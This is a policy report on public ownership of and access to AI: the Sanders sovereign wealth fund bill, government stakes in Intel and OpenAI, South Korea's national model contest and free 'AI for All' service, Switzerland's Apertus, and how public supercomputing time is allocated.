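Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of every large American AI company, and he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill is unlikely to become law in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It is still the most detailed plan for public ownership of AI, and it shows what a government would have to decide.

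Companies would pay a one-time tax in newly created shares. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent. When a company later issued more shares, including to its own staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number, which would keep the public's holding at half.

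The tax would fall on any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business covers data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust over time. The fund would therefore own half of many companies that have no model of their own. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI operations.

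A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allow. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve for five years, could not hold AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

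The Senate's minority party would have less influence than the four-seat limit implies. Senior members of both parties would be consulted on the lists for five seats, but not on the lists for chair and vice-chair. If one party held the White House and both chambers, it would control every list and every appointment.

The bill would allow Congress to spend five per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing. Congress would have to pass a law to release the money, and could decide against making any direct payments.

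The U.S. Senate bill has no clause on access to AI models, so it does not give Americans a free service, a price limit, a licence to any model's weights or a say in when a company releases a model.

### What the money comes to

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value from current share prices and promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person. If the estimate is right, a five per cent payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The table applies the same five per cent payout to the other stakes. OpenAI appears twice because its last completed funding round, in March, valued it at $852 billion, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding* reports that it has been seeking new money at a valuation of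 about $1.4 trillion.

| Public holding | Value | Payout a year at 5% | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 9.9% of Intel, early November price | $24 billion | $1.2 billion | about $4 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | about $10 |
| 5% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $103 |
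| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |

The source of the cash is much less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends. He acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. Since a company pays the same dividend on every share, the private owners of the other half would have to receive as much as the fund. To deliver $350 billion a year to the public, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, more than all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024.

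Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the payments would shrink. If the fund fell as far as Intel's shares did between June and November, the $1,030 would become about $400.

Supporters of these schemes usually point to Alaska, which has put part of its oil revenue into a state fund for 50 years and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund has over $89 billion in assets, according to a summary of the Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people, so a five per cent payout would have been about $6,000 each. Residents received a sixth of that in 2025. If Congress passed on the same proportion of the AI fund's payout, each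 American would get about $170.

A resource dividend like Alaska's also gives people money, not the resource, so Alaskans buy their petrol like anyone else. A payment of $1,030 would cover four years of a chatbot subscription at $20 a month, while $6 would cover about nine days. People can spend cash on something they need more than AI, but small, equal payments are a poor way to widen access. The $2.1 billion a year from a stake in OpenAI could instead buy that subscription for nearly nine million people who could not otherwise afford it.

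### Using votes to require access

Shareholders rarely give a company direct orders. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders elect the directors, who run the business. A government that wanted a free service would need enough votes to elect directors who favoured one. Those directors could then tell the managers to offer it, cap subscription prices, or publish the weights of an older model.

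A government with a passive stake cannot use its shares to replace a company's directors. The Intel agreement, for example, generally commits the government to vote for the board's own candidates. A five per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government little influence even with full voting rights, because other shareholders could easily outvote it. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the company's nonprofit foundation also chooses the directors.

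The Sanders commission would be far stronger. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, and it would usually win contested votes because some private shareholders do not vote. But the bill directs it to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and does not list access as a goal. The bill protects directors from lawsuits when they put the listed goals ahead of profit, so a director who voted for an expensive free service would have to argue that it served one of them. Other shareholders could argue that it threatened solvency.

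An industry-wide price cap would face another obstacle. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, and price is one of the main things they compete on. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when the public's directors in every company have the same goals. If the rule were enforced, the commission would probably have to win free access one company at a time, for reasons specific to each.

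What citizens want as owners also conflicts with what they want as users. A free service costs the company money, and a public fund with half the shares would bear about half of that cost through lower dividends. A commission that promised every household a cheque would find it hard to vote for cheaper AI, especially if most voters valued the cheque more.

A government can get some control without buying a large stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel acquired U.S. Steel, the US government obtained a "golden share", which gives it a veto over certain decisions, such as closing plants, but is not an ordinary ownership stake. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over ending a free service or withdrawing a model. Such a veto would protect access that people already had but could not create new access.

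Intel's deal also gave the government a warrant, a right to buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip-manufacturing business. At the early November share price of about $55, using the warrant would have gained the government more than $8 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. This gives Intel's owners a strong reason to keep the factories, without giving the government any extra votes. A similar warrant could come into force if an AI company broke a promise about access.

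### Owner, regulator and customer at once

Critics of public stakes worry most that the government would regulate companies it partly owns. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot stay neutral as a part-owner because it also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that DeHaven also considers Norway and Alaska poor precedents, since their funds came from resources the governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from the public's books, art, journalism and code, so the public has a prior claim on the wealth.

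The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why the conflict of interest would matter for access. If the US government had held five per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic at the time, which is what the reported talks would have produced, disabling Anthropic's newest models might have raised the value of the government's own shares. Anthropic's customers would then have had good reason to doubt the order, even if it was justified on security grounds.

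This temptation grows with the size of the stake. A payout of $2 billion a year from OpenAI is tiny next to federal spending of about $7 trillion. The Sanders fund's $350 billion would equal about five per cent of that spending, and a government that relied on it would have a serious financial reason to avoid any rule that hurt AI profits, including one that made access cheaper.

Officials can also misuse a small stake, or the negotiations over one. According to papers from a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel in August 2025 not to think of the government's demand as a negotiation, and said that rejecting it would have consequences he could not predict. Intel's lawyers deny that the board gave in to pressure and say it won better terms. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. *How a thuggish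 White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, cites two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment who warned that a US sovereign wealth fund could become a way to reward the president's friends.

The government might also feel obliged to rescue a company it owned. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the risk to 2008, when governments bailed out firms they considered too big to fail. The Sanders bill would prohibit using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money.

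Supporters have two main replies. The first is to ensure that the people who vote the government's shares neither regulate the companies nor answer to those who do. The Sanders bill attempts this by giving commissioners fixed terms, setting conflict-of-interest rules and letting the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission would still be part of the Treasury, though, and Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have weakened this kind of job protection. The second is to make the public's income depend less on any one company, as OpenAI's proposed fund would do by also investing outside the AI industry.

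The other reply is to limit the government's votes, as in the Intel deal. That prevents officials from running the company through its shares, but not from influencing it by other means. In November 2026 Nvidia, in which the government had no stake, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after its board forced him out. The board cited input from senior US officials on whether his return posed a security risk. Limiting votes also removes the only power of a shareholder that the government could use to widen access, so a public stake that meets the critics' objection can deliver little except money.

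A government that wants access could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for it separately in the investment agreement. A promise to charge schools no more than a stated price, or to keep a free service running for ten years, is specific enough for courts to enforce and outsiders to check, and it doesn't require a public official on the board. Governments have the most leverage when a company needs their money, as Intel did in 2025. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 and does not need the government's cash, but it has offered the public free shares worth about $43 billion, and Washington could ask for access in place of some of them.

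## Who can use the AI models that governments have already paid for?

South Korea and Switzerland each paid for AI models with public use in mind, so they did not have to bargain for access through shares. South Korea helps companies train models and is about to offer several of them to the whole country as a free service. Switzerland's public universities trained a model, Apertus, and published it for anyone in the world to download, but have largely left others to run it.

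### South Korea's contest for a national model

In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build large AI models without starting from foreign weights. The government offered processors, data and help with recruiting staff, worth about 200 billion won ($136 million) according to The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project*, but the budgets in 동아일보's *국민 앞에 선 ‘국가대표 AI’, 중간 발표로 확인한 K-AI의 현주소* (2025) add up to 245 billion won. The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading models released in the previous six months, so it would rise as those models improved.

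The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained in 2027, but it dropped two in the first round, in January 2026. Naver Cloud was dropped because of doubts about how independent its model's data was, not because of the model's technical quality (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The ministry then ran an extra round, and a team led by the start-up Motif Technologies took the open place. The prize included the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 processors (Asia Business Daily, *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*).

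The government had promised to release the first models as open source in the first half of 2026. Anyone can now download several of them, but the ministry never required a common licence. *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026) shows how much the terms differ. Suppose a Korean software firm adapts one of three models built partly with public money to read medical records, and wants to give hospitals a copy to run themselves. If it used SK Telecom's A.X K1, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, it could do so freely. With Upstage's Solar Open 2, it would have to keep "Solar" in the model's name and credit the original. With LG's K-EXAONE, it would need a separate agreement before selling the adapted model to anyone.

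Kim would tie the obligations to the amount of support, much like a funding threshold with several steps. A team that trained its model on large public allocations would owe more to researchers, government and other Korean businesses than one that received a little help with testing.

### A free service for the whole country

Most Koreans will never download a model, but AI for All will give them hosted access through three services from 15 December. The services will use several models from the contest alongside the operators' own.

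Anyone in South Korea will be able to use AI for Everyone, free and without usage limits, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), published on the government's news site. Other accounts say it is for "citizens", which would exclude more than two million foreign residents if the operators took the word literally. People will probably have to sign up for each service separately. Kakao's service will work inside KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, and SK Telecom plans to take requests by phone call and text message from people who struggle with apps, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (The Korea Times, 2026).

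Reports differ on how much of the service must run on Korean models. 경향신문's *정부, 국민 누구나 쓰는 ‘모두의 AI’ 공모 본격 착수···연내 출시 목표* gives two minimums: 50 per cent for models that meet the state's standard of independence, and 30 per cent for Korean models from companies other than the operator. If one model can count towards both, half of the service could run on foreign models. The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026) describes the 30 per cent as additional, which would leave at most 20 per cent for foreign models. Han and Shin's *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (2026) includes a question session in which an SK Telecom executive gave a third version, a 50-30-20 split in which no single model may exceed half.

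The stricter reading fits better with the ministry's other rules, which allow foreign models only where Korean ones cannot do a job properly and give no state support for using them.

### Who pays, and what happens to the data

The South Korean government is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 processors in 2026. It plans to spend 250 billion won (about $170 million) a year from 2027 to 2030, according to 머니투데이's *'AI for All'* (2026). In 2027, 170 billion won will go to renting processors, 30 billion to the operators' running costs, and 50 billion to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The annual budget is a little over $3 per resident.

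If demand exceeds the publicly funded computing, the companies must cover the shortfall and keep essential functions free, though they may charge for premium features and specialised services (Bahk, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*, 2026). It is less clear how long this duty will last. In May the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the state-backed models would be free until 2028, and that free access after that would depend on companies investing more (머니투데이, *K-AI, 기본 기능은 무료 제공돼야*, 2026). The later budget plan, which runs through 2030, may extend the guarantee.

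Naver, the country's largest online platform, decided not to apply, reportedly because it expected too little return on the investment. The companies that did apply may want user data. An industry official quoted in The Korea Times' *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (2026) named large-scale data as one reason to take part despite the cost. President Lee Jae Myung has described a similar arrangement, in which the government pays for the service and companies build businesses on the data.

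The rules on that data are not yet settled. The privacy regulator's guidance this year tells providers of generative AI to state whether they train models on what users type and how users can refuse (최, 2026, *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야*). From 9 March 2027, an amended law will let companies develop AI with personal data they collected lawfully, if anonymised data is not enough, the work has a public benefit and the regulator approves (세계일보, *프롬프트 인젝션·과도한 권한 위험"… 에이전틱 AI 기준 만든다*). AI for All will help people with taxes, certificates and payments, so its records could be much more sensitive than an ordinary chatbot's.

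### Vouchers and a data dividend

Two weeks before the launch, Lee told his cabinet that he opposed simply making the service free. He proposed giving people vouchers to spend with the operator they preferred, so the companies would compete for them. His "data dividend" would pay more to people who used the service more. Bae suggested loyalty points for users who agreed to share records of their activity, according to OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로*.

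A voucher has a value, so officials would have to decide how much AI each person gets, which is hard to combine with unlimited use. Vouchers would also make the operators compete for public money, but in September Bae had promised that the programme would "never encourage competition among the consortia", as Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026) reported.

The data dividend would rise with use, so it would favour people who already use AI a great deal. Roughly a third of Koreans do not use AI at all, and the service exists partly to reach them. The dividend would also give everyone a reason to make pointless requests when processors are limited.

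### What "unlimited" can mean

The 512 processors would have to serve 51 million people, or about 100,000 people each. The Korea Times cites Nvidia's test data, in which one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second while running Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. At that speed, 512 processors running day and night would produce 442 billion tokens a day. That is about 8,700 tokens per person, or about 6,500 English words and probably fewer Korean ones.

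People don't spread their questions evenly over 24 hours, though. The Korea Times assumes that demand at the busiest time is six times the average. A system built for that peak can use only a sixth of its capacity over the day, which leaves about 1,100 words per person, or three answers of ordinary length. The table repeats the calculation for the roughly 2,000 processors the government expects to rent next year.

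| | 512 processors (2026) | 2,000 processors (2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Words per resident per day, running constantly | 6,500 | 25,400 |
| Words per resident per day, allowing for the peak | 1,100 | 4,200 |
| The same, if only 10 million people use the service | 5,500 | 21,600 |

These figures are probably generous. SK Telecom's main model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as Llama 3.3. Larger models generally run more slowly, although many use only some of their parameters for each token. Agents also need more computing than chatbots. An agent that generated 10,000 tokens while booking a holiday would use one resident's weekly share of the 2026 capacity.

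The ministry is far more cautious than the Korea Times, whose estimate works out at about 72,000 daily users per processor, assuming four short answers a day. The ministry expects next year's processors to serve about 10 million people, or roughly 4,800 each. At the ministry's ratio, the 512 processors available at launch would serve only 2.4 million people, while each of the three operators hopes for about five million monthly users by the end of the year. Some people will use more than one service, but the companies will probably need their own processors almost immediately if they come close to those targets.

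So "unlimited" can only mean that nobody counts a user's questions. The operator still decides which model answers them. KT's system sends everyday questions to light models and difficult ones to stronger models, which the company says cuts token use by 16 to 20 per cent (민, 2026, *KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출시… AI 엮어 검색서 실행까지*). That would let the same machines handle up to a quarter more work, but two people with "unlimited" access may get answers of different quality without knowing it.

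The government could supply more processors. By Kim's figures, the 512 equal about five per cent of the 10,456 that a 2025 purchase set aside for government use. But universities, start-ups and the model teams want those machines too.

### Apertus

Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, trained Apertus on a public supercomputer in Lugano and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and code, so outsiders can check what the model learned from and retrain it. The Apache 2.0 licence gives Swiss users the same rights as everyone else.

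Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The developers continued training the original models and added image understanding, an optional mode for reasoning before answering, and experimental speech input. The model can now take in about 200,000 English words at once, four times as many as before, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

A person with a good computer can run the smaller version at home, but the larger one needs expensive hardware, so most people who want it depend on a host. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, offered Apertus to business customers at its launch. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre now runs version 1.5 for its own users and, through them, for Swiss academics (CSCS, 2026). Anyone in the world can chat with the smaller model on the Public AI Inference Utility website without an account.

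The Utility relies on donated processors and advertising subsidies, and plans to sell premium tiers. By default, it does not train models on people's conversations. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), it exists because national supercomputing centres are not equipped to answer public requests around the clock. Swiss public money paid for a model that nobody can take back, but the public's free use of it depends largely on donors. Korea instead pays to run a service, which could end when its budget runs out.

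The Utility attracted more than 15,000 users in its first week, according to Public AI. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. Downloads are a poor guide to use because software can fetch the same files repeatedly. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

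The best-documented users of Apertus chose it as much for control as for quality. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, including migration files, without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, also adapted Apertus for its SEA-LION project, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that knowing exactly what data went into a model matters for research. The Utility also hosts a version of SEA-LION, so people outside Singapore can use it for free.

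### A weaker system for everyone?

A government can give everyone AI that is worse than what the richest users buy. In its developers' own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored well below other open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for clients, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The estimate is more credible because Artificialy has an interest in praising the model.

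Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and was better at indicating when it lacked information, but it still trailed commercial models in giving answers fully supported by the sources. Liip has not used it in client projects. One wrong answer, about Zurich's population, was partly due to the search software, which had picked an outdated source.

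Korea's gap is harder to measure. Bae rated its service at almost 90 per cent of the level of paid foreign products but named no test, so the figure means little. In a December 2025 comparison, LG's K-EXAONE scored 104 per cent of what two rival open-weight models did, but neither was its maker's strongest. Stanford University's AI Index, which Kim cites as a measure of the frontier in 2026, put the best American models 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones in March. If Bae's figure were on a similar scale, which is far from certain, Korea's service would be nearly four times as far behind as China's leaders were.

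Small differences in accuracy between models also grow when an agent has to complete many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step task without an error about 82 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent accuracy per step, the figure falls to about 36 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show how a model that seems nearly as good as a stronger one in conversation could be much worse at filing a tax return.

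However, the paid frontier models may be the wrong comparison for most people. ChatGPT has more than 23 million users in South Korea, but only 1.8 million Koreans pay for any AI service, according to TNW's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026). Everyone else uses a limited free version or nothing. The third of the population that does not use AI could gain a lot from a weaker system if it is easy to use. ChatGPT users are harder to win over, and Lee himself asked why they would leave a service they find more convenient.

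The Korean government's best case for AI for All is the link to public services. It plans to connect 31 of them this year, including tax advice and about 100 kinds of certificate. For those tasks, a weaker model that can file a form is more useful than a stronger one that can only explain it. But this advantage comes from access to state systems rather than from Korean models, and the government could give foreign chatbots the same access.

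AI agents already face access problems in the private sector. Korea's railway company blocked Pickle, a popular privately built agent, from booking tickets. The country's three mobile carriers have stopped AI agents from making enquiries for customers, and two of those carriers, SK Telecom and KT, are leading AI for All teams.

### Paying for better models, or building one together

TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* (2026) argues that governments should concentrate on access and give up on unlimited chatbots, because taxpayers would be funding an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Governments could instead buy people subscriptions to the best commercial models. At $20 a month, Korea's budget of 250 billion won would cover about 700,000 people for a year, less than 1.5 per cent of the population. The ministry expects the same money to serve 10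 million people on Korean models. Even if a government negotiated the price down to a tenth, the budget would cover only about seven million, and an order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June could still end their access.

Countries could also create an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European countries created together because none of their national manufacturers could match Boeing alone. Several governments would share the cost of training one strong model, and each could then run it on its own computers. Pooling could help Switzerland, where the Apertus model already uses a significant share of the available public computing and a much larger model would crowd out other research. Korea divides its support among competing teams.

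Pooling resources would not end the race TechRadar describes, but it would let governments share the cost. The results so far are discouraging, since the 20 institutions in OpenEuroLLM have produced unremarkable models. A joint project would also have to satisfy governments that want their own model. Korea's contest, for example, requires teams to train from scratch in Korea, so a jointly trained model would not qualify. Airbus took decades to catch up with Boeing, but a shared AI model would be out of date within months unless the project's members kept paying to replace it.

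Open weights let countries pool their work more loosely. AI Singapore could build on a Swiss-trained model without a treaty, a joint budget or anyone's permission. However, adapted versions inherit the original's weaknesses, and Teo says that a fully open project has to do without some useful data.

A shared or national model could be worth having even if it never matches the leading private models. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Kim similarly argues that Korean open-weight models could serve as a fallback, keeping essential services running if a foreign provider withdrew. The fallback only works if an agency has already secured the processors, finished its security checks and trained engineers to run the model.

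## Who goes first when publicly funded computing time is scarce?

On most publicly funded supercomputers, the projects that a panel of experts ranks highest go first. Governments also divide time according to who paid for the machine, set aside the share owed to the host country, sell some, and keep some for themselves. Officials designed most of these rules for researchers who need a machine for months, so some would not suit a public chatbot.

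University researchers compete hard for publicly funded computing time because few have much computing of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. GPUs are the processors that train and run most AI models. Eighty-five per cent of those surveyed had no budget for renting more.

### Letting experts choose

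INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, awards 60 per cent of the available time on the department's most powerful supercomputers. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, including those at companies. International experts judge the science, the laboratories that run the machines check whether each project is technically ready, and a committee makes the final choice. For 2026 it chose 75 of 143 proposals, according to OLCF (2025), the Oak Ridge centre that runs the Frontier supercomputer. Applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours, each of which is an hour on one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

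Universities led four of the ten projects that OLCF highlighted, government laboratories led four, and two companies, Qubit Pharmaceuticals and Type One Energy, led the others. Neither company is a large technology firm. The split across all 75 awards could be different. The committee also sets aside 10 per cent of the time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years, and 14 of them won awards.

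The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives smaller amounts to many more people. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024, pooling computers, data and models from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. One partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Split equally among 900 teams, that would give each team the use of one GPU for about 46 days. INCITE expects awards of at least 500,000 node-hours on Frontier, according to its *Call for Proposals*. Each node has four GPUs, so the smallest of these awards would provide twice as many GPU-hours as Voltage Park's whole donation, although on older processors.

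Applying to NAIRR takes a form and a three-page request, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) from Granted, a company that sells grant-finding software. US-based researchers at universities, nonprofits and public agencies can apply, as can small companies that already hold federal grants. Recipients have to publish their results, which rules out most secret commercial work. If a good project asks for a machine that is full, the programme moves it to one with room, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money pays mainly for coordination, training and a single website, so NAIRR will still depend on agencies and companies for the computers.

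Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of public AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. The government awards time through calls of different sizes, some with quick reviews. A plan the government published in January 2025 recommended appointing programme directors who could give large amounts of time to promising projects on their own judgement.

That idea is attractive because it is fast. In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at seven British organisations that run or fund research computing, and concluded that expert review limits these services more than hardware does. Operators described reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the science and the computing request separately.

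### Dividing time by who paid

Under the founding regulation of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, the EU's share of the time on each machine matches its share of the cost (EUR-Lex). That share cannot exceed 50 per cent for the largest machines or 35 per cent for mid-range ones. The country or group of countries that hosts the machine gets the rest. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (Council of the European Union, 2024) amended the rules to apply the 50 per cent limit to supercomputers built for AI.

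Suppose the EU pays 35 per cent of the cost of a mid-range machine with 1,000 GPUs that runs for 90 per cent of the year. The machine supplies about 7.88 million GPU-hours a year, and the EU can assign 2.76 million of them.

| Part of the machine's time | GPU-hours a year | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Host country's share | 5.12 million | Whoever the host country chooses |
| EU's share, free use | At least 2.21 million | Public-sector users, companies doing EU-funded research, and small firms developing new products |
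| EU's share, commercial use | At most 0.55 million | Companies that pay the market price |

Users of the EU's share normally have to be in a member country or a country associated with an EU research or digital programme. A company can get at most 50,000 GPU-hours under EuroHPC's medium-sized "Fast Lane" scheme, according to Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency. At that size, the free hours in the example would cover 44 projects. Users have to share what they learn openly, except for small firms working on their own products.

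Reserving 35 per cent of a supercomputer for EuroHPC projects is realistic, since Czechia already does so with its Karolina machine. Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025) shows the EU paying about the same share of the budget for mid-range machines and upgrades, €53.6 million of €153.1 million. Two of the Karolina users who won EuroHPC prizes in 2025 came from a German fusion company and a Turkish AI company, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*.

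By late 2025, EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of 62,000 each. Some companies got much more, including four startups that received 8 million GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU (2025).

The public gets a smaller share of computing time at the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", which are much larger sites run by private consortia. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more member states must at least match it. If the EU pays 17 per cent and the member states together pay the same, the public gets 34 per cent of the time and the consortium controls the rest.

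The EU may give some of its computing time free to European developers of open frontier models. EuroHPC would choose the developers through a competition, and they would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This is a version of the "public money, public model" clause in which developers receive computing time instead of money.

### Time owed to the host

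A host can also earn time on equipment without paying for it. Chile's Atacama Desert has some of the clearest skies in the world, and foreign institutions have built many of their best telescopes there. In return for a site they could hardly match at home, they give Chilean astronomers 10 per cent of the observing time, which the Chileans compete for among themselves.

A region that hosts an AI data centre could ask for the same deal, with a tenth of the capacity reserved for its residents, schools or hospitals. It would have less bargaining power than Chile, because many places can offer the land, electricity and network connection a data centre needs.

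### Selling time and holding some back

EuroHPC charges companies the market price for ordinary commercial work, and the income helps pay to run the machines. It can sell no more than a fifth of the EU's share of computing time on each machine, which stops paying customers from crowding out researchers.

Vouchers let people choose which machine to use instead of assigning them one. ACCESS, a US programme that shares academic supercomputers, awards researchers credits that they can exchange for time on different machines. An hour on a more powerful machine uses more credits, at rates based on performance tests. Researchers don't have to apply again if a different machine turns out to suit their work better.

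Governments also put their own needs first. EuroHPC's director must grant direct access when the EU requests it for an emergency or considers it essential for security or defence. The EuroHPC regulation doesn't limit how much computing time this can use. In the United States, most of the computing time left after INCITE's share goes to projects that serve the Department of Energy's own mission.

The department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is a larger programme of this kind. It aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research on national priorities such as energy and security. Twenty-four organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to take part in December 2025.

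Outsiders join the Genesis Mission mainly as partners. The order directs the department to work with organisations that have useful AI, data, computing or scientific expertise, through joint research agreements and partnerships with its laboratories. It doesn't give other scientists a general right to apply for time. That favours companies, which have chips and models to offer. University researchers without chips or models can still compete for time through INCITE, which is offering up to 60 per cent of the time on the department's Frontier and Aurora supercomputers for 2027.

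### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who loses out | How insiders could capture the time | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert review (INCITE) | Small projects and people new to supercomputing | Experienced teams know what reviewers want | About five months |
| Light review (NAIRR) | Firms without federal grants, and anyone with secret results | Harder, because most awards are small | About 6 to 11 weeks |
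| Share of cost (EuroHPC) | Countries that don't take part, and larger firms that can't pay | The host controls at least half of the time | A few days to six months |
| Host's share (Chile) | Foreign users | A small national community divides it | Months |
| Fees | People who can't pay | The richest buyers can take whatever is for sale | Immediate, if there is room |
| Government priority | Everyone else in the queue | Officials decide what counts as a priority | Immediate |

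INCITE stopped taking proposals for 2026 on 16 June 2025, according to the Argonne centre that runs Aurora (ALCF 2025), and announced the awards on 17 November. NAIRR decides on requests by the end of the month after each monthly deadline. At EuroHPC, small AI projects can start within a few days, but the very largest requests can take up to six months (IT4Innovations, *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, 2026).

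Expert panels make political favours harder to grant, but they tend to reward people who already know the system. Zachariadis and colleagues found that the barriers were highest for early-career researchers without an established supervisor and for fields such as biology and the social sciences, where few people have used supercomputers. Some British services also consider past use when they award more time, which discourages waste but puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have less past use to point to.

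Staff at the laboratories that run the machines are insiders too. INCITE (2026) lists a project led by a physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that has 2.4 million node-hours on three machines, including a million on Frontier, which Oak Ridge runs. Outside experts helped to judge the award, so it may be well deserved. But the laboratories also check whether applicants are technically ready, and their own scientists have an obvious advantage in knowing what will pass.

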